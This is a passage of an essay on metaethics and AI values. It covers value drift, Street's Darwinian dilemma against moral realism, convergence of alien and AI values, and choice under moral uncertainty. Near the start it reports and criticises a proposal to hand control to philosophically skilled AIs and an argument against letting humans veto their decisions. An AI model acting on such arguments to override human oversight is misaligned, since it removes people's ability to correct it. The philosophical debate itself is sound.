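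Under the proposal, the AIs would need to show before taking over that they had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy, and changed their minds only for good reasons. They would first have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as how to run a company. Humans could keep the solar system, and perhaps a legal way to take back control. The blogger guesses that a future without this handover would be worth less than 1% of the best one, but that figure depends on the same disputed way of scoring futures as MacAskill's 10%.

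The dilemma is too simple because the speed of drift matters even if drift is inevitable, as the difference between the rows of the table shows. A society that changes slowly has time to notice a mistake while some of its members still care about what it is losing. Minds that think a thousand times faster than humans might go through a thousand years of moral change in one year, before anyone could object.

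The essay also argues against letting humans veto the AIs' decisions, which it compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But we know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins. Ethics has no agreed measure of success, and the essay concedes that moral answers seem harder to verify than answers in many other fields.

So reflection might lead to worse values. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan is to trust only AIs that have shown great skill at philosophy, and then to ask them whether their conclusions are objectively true or merely what they endorse. But AIs that had reasoned their way to a terrible conclusion would probably also be convinced it was true, since they would be checking it with the same judgement that is in doubt. Much depends on whether careful reasoners tend to reach the same answers.

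Open-ended change is much safer when people can reverse it. Suppose that freezing present values guarantees a future worth 60, while letting them change is equally likely to lead to a future worth 100 or one worth 10. Change is then worth 55 on average, slightly less than freezing. But if people could recognise half of the bad outcomes in time and return to the future worth 60, change would be worth 67.5 on average.

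People whose values have changed for the worse may see nothing to reverse. Akon, living happily after the bargain, would not ask anyone to undo it. A safeguard therefore has to rely partly on people who have not changed in the same way. Many communities could develop separately and at different speeds, so that each has outsiders who can tell it what it has lost. This would also restore some of the variety that Hanson thinks modern culture lacks.

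Somebody would still have to stop the communities from conquering one another, and the rules for doing so would themselves be values that could not be allowed to drift far. Even a short list of such rules would favor some communities' values over others'. The Babyeaters, for example, could not accept a rule that anyone may leave the community they were born into, because their children would leave.

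## Whether any standard stands above both sets of values

Most humans would think it obviously fair to let people leave the community they were born into, but a Babyeater would think it monstrous. Humans who impose this rule may be acting on a truth the Babyeaters have missed, or only on what humans happen to care about.

Charles Darwin raised this problem in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He thought they would still have a conscience. Various animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and he thought they might likewise have a sense of right and wrong that led them to behave very differently.

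### Four answers

Moral realists think the sister could be wrong even if everyone in the hive agreed with her. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) defines realism as the view that some truths about value do not depend on anybody's evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgements about what is good. Realists think that Hitler, given what he valued, was depraved whatever anyone, including Hitler, might conclude on reflection. His depravity still depended partly on his own attitudes, because he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace. C. S. Lewis believed in a standard of this kind.

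Moral realists disagree about whether believing a moral truth motivates someone to act on it. Internalists think that anyone who believes an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it, while externalists think a person could sincerely believe it and not care. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that neither view guarantees good behaviour. If externalists are right, a society could discover the moral truth and ignore it. If internalists are right, people might avoid learning a truth that would make them give up what they want, much as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

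Antirealists deny that there are independent truths of this kind. Constructivists, for example, think what is right for a mind depends on what it would endorse in reflective equilibrium, where its judgements fit together and fit the facts. Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes instead of describing anything. For them, "killing brothers is wrong" is closer to a vow to oppose the killing than to a report that humans dislike it.

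| View | Preserving human values | Modifying alien values | Letting successors replace us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, with capable minds converging | Worthwhile where they are correct | Evidence and argument may be enough | Less to fear from a successor that reasons well |
| Realism, with minds that may know the truth and not care | Worthwhile where they are correct | Sound arguments may fail unless the aliens' motives change too | A brilliant successor may still do terrible things |
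| Constructivism | Worthwhile for humans if the values would survive human reflection | Corrects a mistake only if the aliens would endorse the result on reflection | May be a loss by human standards and a gain by the successor's |
| Expressivism | Worthwhile if people, having thought about it, are for it | Humans can favour or oppose it, using the values they have | Acceptable if people, having thought about it, are for it |

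If the sister would endorse killing her brothers even after full reflection, a constructivist would have to say that she is not mistaken about her own duties. An expressivist can still call the killing wrong, and say it would be wrong even if we had grown up in the hive and approved of it, because our present attitudes condemn the killing in that imagined case too. The philosophers Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, who call themselves quasi-realists, have tried to justify talking in this objective-sounding way without believing in independent moral facts.

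### The Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that evolution makes realism very hard to believe. Her argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists must say whether that influence had anything to do with independent truths about value.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, human values are probably mostly wrong.
4. If it did, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.

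For the first step, she notes that people in almost every culture judge, for example, that they have reason to stay alive, to put their own children before strangers and to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack their young. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of these tendencies, and our reflective judgements partly grew out of such tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they had to kill another man's children, and the mothers might not resent them for it.

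A realist could say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If only one of a million possible moral codes were correct, a process unrelated to moral truth would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it.

Street argues that people can't reliably correct their values through reflection if all the values they started with are unreliable, because reflection always tests some values against others. This is a reply to the objection that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and rejected many of them. A scientist can check a theory against the world, but someone who doubts that kindness is good can check it only against other things they value.

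The realist may say that natural selection helped us detect moral truths, just as it gave animals eyes that detect predators. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Jerking a hand away from a hot surface helped our ancestors survive, and so did feeling that a favour called for a favour in return. Both linked a situation to a useful response, and neither had to be true to be useful. Noticing a predator helps because the predator might eat you, but independent moral truths pose no such threat. The simpler explanation also covers the human tendency to treat outsiders worse. Many people now think this tendency is wrong, so it would be odd to explain it by saying that our ancestors had noticed a moral truth.

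Pain seems to be the best counterexample, since a Babyeater child's agony looks bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies that if pain is only a certain sensation, a drug could make a patient enjoy it as people enjoy a massage, and it is hard to see why it would still be bad. If pain has to be a sensation that the creature dislikes, its badness depends on an attitude after all. A realist can answer that raw dislike is not the kind of attitude at issue, and that pain is bad independently of anyone's beliefs about it. Both sides can agree that the agony is bad for the child, but they still disagree about whether the adults have a reason to stop it even if nothing they care about would lead them to.

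### How realists reply

Some realists attack the premises. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* tentatively concludes that Street has no plausible evolutionary hypothesis to support her argument. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that selection tracked moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can safely accept one side of the dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false.

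Schechter says in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* that evolution makes the problem vivid but does not create it. Realists believe that their moral judgements are right much more often than chance would predict. If moral facts neither cause those judgements nor depend on them, realists need some other explanation for this success. They may use their moral beliefs in that explanation, because they have to show that their views fit together, not prove them from nothing.

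In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) argues that the most promising way to explain why our beliefs about value often match the truths about value is through a third factor that accounts for both. He compares his version to a pre-established harmony. On this account, selection favoured creatures that thought survival was good, and survival usually is good, so our ancestors' beliefs were often true even though selection favoured them only for being useful.

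A Babyeater could give the same explanation. It would say that selection favoured Babyeaters who thought eating children was good, and that eating children is good, so Babyeater beliefs are often true. At most one of the two explanations has a true moral premise, but a neutral observer could not tell which from their form. The reply may entitle humans to keep their beliefs, but it is not much use for deciding between two species' values.

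Schechter also observes that logic and mathematics raise a similar puzzle, and few people would stop believing in mathematical truth because of it. Antirealists don't automatically avoid the challenge either. Moral facts could depend on our minds in countless ways, so antirealists need to explain why the dependence makes most of our moral beliefs true. Schechter concludes that the challenge is still open, and that even if it succeeded, it would not prove realism false.

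### Why rejecting realism does not require tolerance

If there is no higher standard, it does not follow that nobody should interfere with alien values, though people sometimes conclude that it does. "Nobody should interfere" is also a moral claim, so if no moral claim holds independently of our attitudes, this one does not either. Someone who cares more about the Babyeater children than about leaving other species alone can reject it.

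Street imagines two communities that use the word "good" for different natural properties. On some antirealist views, they don't contradict each other when they argue about what is good, because each is correct in its own sense of the word. Humans could therefore agree that eating children is "good" in the Babyeaters' sense. But the children would still be dying and humans would still want to save them, so the two sides could be in conflict without disagreeing about any fact.

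Without realism, humans describing a rescue could not assume that the adults were overlooking something or would be grateful once they understood it. The Superhappies would be in the same position on human heartbreak. They could oppose it because of what they care about, and humans could resist for the same reason.

Antirealism still leaves room for moral mistakes. On Street's account, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would reject that judgement after scrutinizing it in light of his other values. Babyeater adults love the children they eat, so reflection could in principle turn them against the practice, although so far it seems to have strengthened their support for it.

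### Why realism does not favour humans

If there is a standard above both species, humans may be the ones who fail it. In *Three Worlds Collide*, humans were wrong about a physical constant, and they could be just as wrong about morals. Few readers will believe that the Babyeaters are right about children, but it is easier to imagine that the Superhappies are right about pain. Forethought expects that, if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as very weird and even alien.

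Realists who expect aliens or artificial minds to converge with us often assume that greater intelligence would lead them to moral truth. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final aim. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common each kind would be. It is also compatible with externalist realism, because a paperclip maximizer might know every moral truth and still keep making paperclips.

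The Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* traces the idea to David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions, and contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's view. According to the post, Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings would ultimately converge as they learned more. A simple but very effective machine might not be a rational agent in this sense. But the post argues that a superintelligence that reliably looked after humans would be one, because it would need to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and relationships.

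A reader objected that Kant's basic principle is purely formal and does not direct anyone towards a particular end. The objection weakens the case for convergence. Under one version of the principle, people should act only on rules that they could want everyone to follow. The Babyeaters might pass this test, since they urged humans to eat their own children too. Kant's demand that people never treat others merely as means would rule out the practice, but the Babyeaters would have to accept that a child counts for as much as an adult.

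The blog describes another way that minds might converge, which is by learning about the world. Every rational agent wants to understand the world, whatever its goals, and a superintelligence might discover a God or cosmic purpose that changed its desires. But we have no good reason to assume this purpose would include humans. A machine designed to be friendly might regretfully put us aside for a higher purpose, and we would then have been better off with a machine that moral discoveries could not change.

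### Should AI have human preferences?

Proposals for aligning AI often assume that it should follow human preferences. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) argues that evolutionary debunking casts doubt on this assumption. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, evolution undermines our moral beliefs in the same way, because it shaped them regardless of whether they were true.

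The most sweeping version of the argument would undermine all our values. We could then not choose a better target for AI, because any choice would rely on equally suspect values. Dale and Saad think narrower versions are more plausible. They cite arguments that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for selfishness and for favouring one's own species, but leave the case for impartial benevolence intact. If those arguments are right, the preference for humans that Panickssery called hardwired is suspect, and an AI that copied it from us would be copying a mistake.

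The difficulty remains even if antirealism is true, because people may want to give up values that turn out to have disreputable origins. Someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong might drop this belief after learning why humans evolved to hold it, because by their own standards the evolutionary evidence counts against it. An AI that followed human preferences would therefore have to decide which debunking arguments humans would accept on reflection.

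An AI might also encounter such debunking arguments after its release and change its aims. Dale and Saad would rather it changed too little than too much, because accepting a bad argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while accepting a sound one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks. The parliament could act only when most or all of its members agreed, and humans could update the members.

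In a toy test, three copies of a language model play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The testers give them made-up evidence that evolution is the only reason humans think early death is bad. The copies then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If killing requires a unanimous vote, one refusal is enough to save the person.

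This caution makes sense for a civilisation whose values are at least decent. Babyeaters who followed the same advice would build an AI that was very slow to abandon their practice of eating children.

### What would count as evidence of convergence?

People can study whether minds converge without first deciding whether moral realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a forum post, notes that a realist and an antirealist could both expect all humans to agree after enough reflection and still disagree about whether the shared view was true. They could also both expect humans never to agree.

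Many philosophers think that lasting disagreement would refute realism. Hassan describes the disagreement they have in mind in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* as one that would persist even if everyone were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Enoch tentatively concludes in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement is a less serious problem for realism than people usually think. A realist who thinks that some minds cannot see moral truths should expect disagreement.

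Agreement between civilisations would not prove realism either. Penguins and seals evolved flippers separately because flippers help both swim. Similarly, civilisations might all value keeping promises because groups whose members break them do not last. It would be stronger evidence if unrelated civilisations all came to care about creatures too weak to help or threaten them, since that concern is harder to explain by its usefulness.

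The civilisations would also have to reach their views independently. Human cultures have often changed one another's values by force. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. AIs that learned from human writing would not have reached their views independently either, so the views of minds that developed without human examples would be better evidence.

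Even sincere agreement may not last. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. They are close together now but could be far apart after 100 miles. It would therefore help to know whether people who start with different values move closer together or further apart as they correct their mistakes and think for longer.

Many people expect humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Forethought finds this less plausible than either broad convergence or almost none. If only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as possible, shared human nature is too weak to lead everyone there, and anything that could would probably lead other minds there too. But if good values form a broad region, as Grace suggests, shared human nature might be enough to lead people to it.

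We have observed only one evolved civilisation, our own. Humans would share many values whether or not all capable minds converge on the same values, so our agreement with one another is very weak evidence either way.

### Choosing while unsure

People who are unsure which moral theory is right could follow the one they think most likely, or they could weight each theory's verdict by how probable they think the theory is. Suppose humans are deciding whether to accept a painless life. They are 60% confident in a theory on which this would be a loss of 20, and 40% confident in one on which it would be a gain of 50.

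| Choice | Loss theory (60%) | Gain theory (40%) | Weighted total | Total if the loss theory's units count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept for good | −20 | +50 | +8 | −4 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, find out which theory is right, then choose | −5 | +45 | +15 | +12 |

If they follow the more likely theory, they will refuse, and they would still refuse if the possible gain were five million. Dale and Saad therefore object that this method ignores the stakes. Weighting the theories takes the stakes into account, but it requires comparing a unit of loss on one theory with a unit of gain on the other, and nobody knows how to do that. If a unit of loss counts for twice as much, acceptance goes from the better permanent choice to the worse one.

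Forethought recommends acting mainly on the assumption that the values of humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge. Suppose they would not, and someone with a billionth of the world's power increased their share a hundredfold. By their own standards, the future would still be worth only about a millionth of what it would be if they had all the power. If values do converge, the same person could probably do more good by making survival or a good future slightly more likely. But this comparison assumes that value counts for as much in a world without convergence as in one with it. MacAskill says he probably cares more about what happens in a world with convergence, and admits that this reason for focusing on convergence is much more debatable.

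Waiting is the best choice in both columns of the table because it loses little and leaves both permanent choices open. But it is worthwhile only if people can learn from it, since otherwise it would be worth 3 on the original scale, less than accepting at once.

Waiting can also be terrible for those it leaves in danger. Dale and Saad acknowledge that a parliament that does nothing until its members agree would be a bad way to drive a car or fight a battle. Babyeater children would keep dying while humans tried to settle metaethics. Protecting the children without rewriting the adults' minds, if humans could do it, would be the more reversible course. If the rescuers later decided they had been wrong, they could release the adults, but they could not bring back children who had died while they waited.
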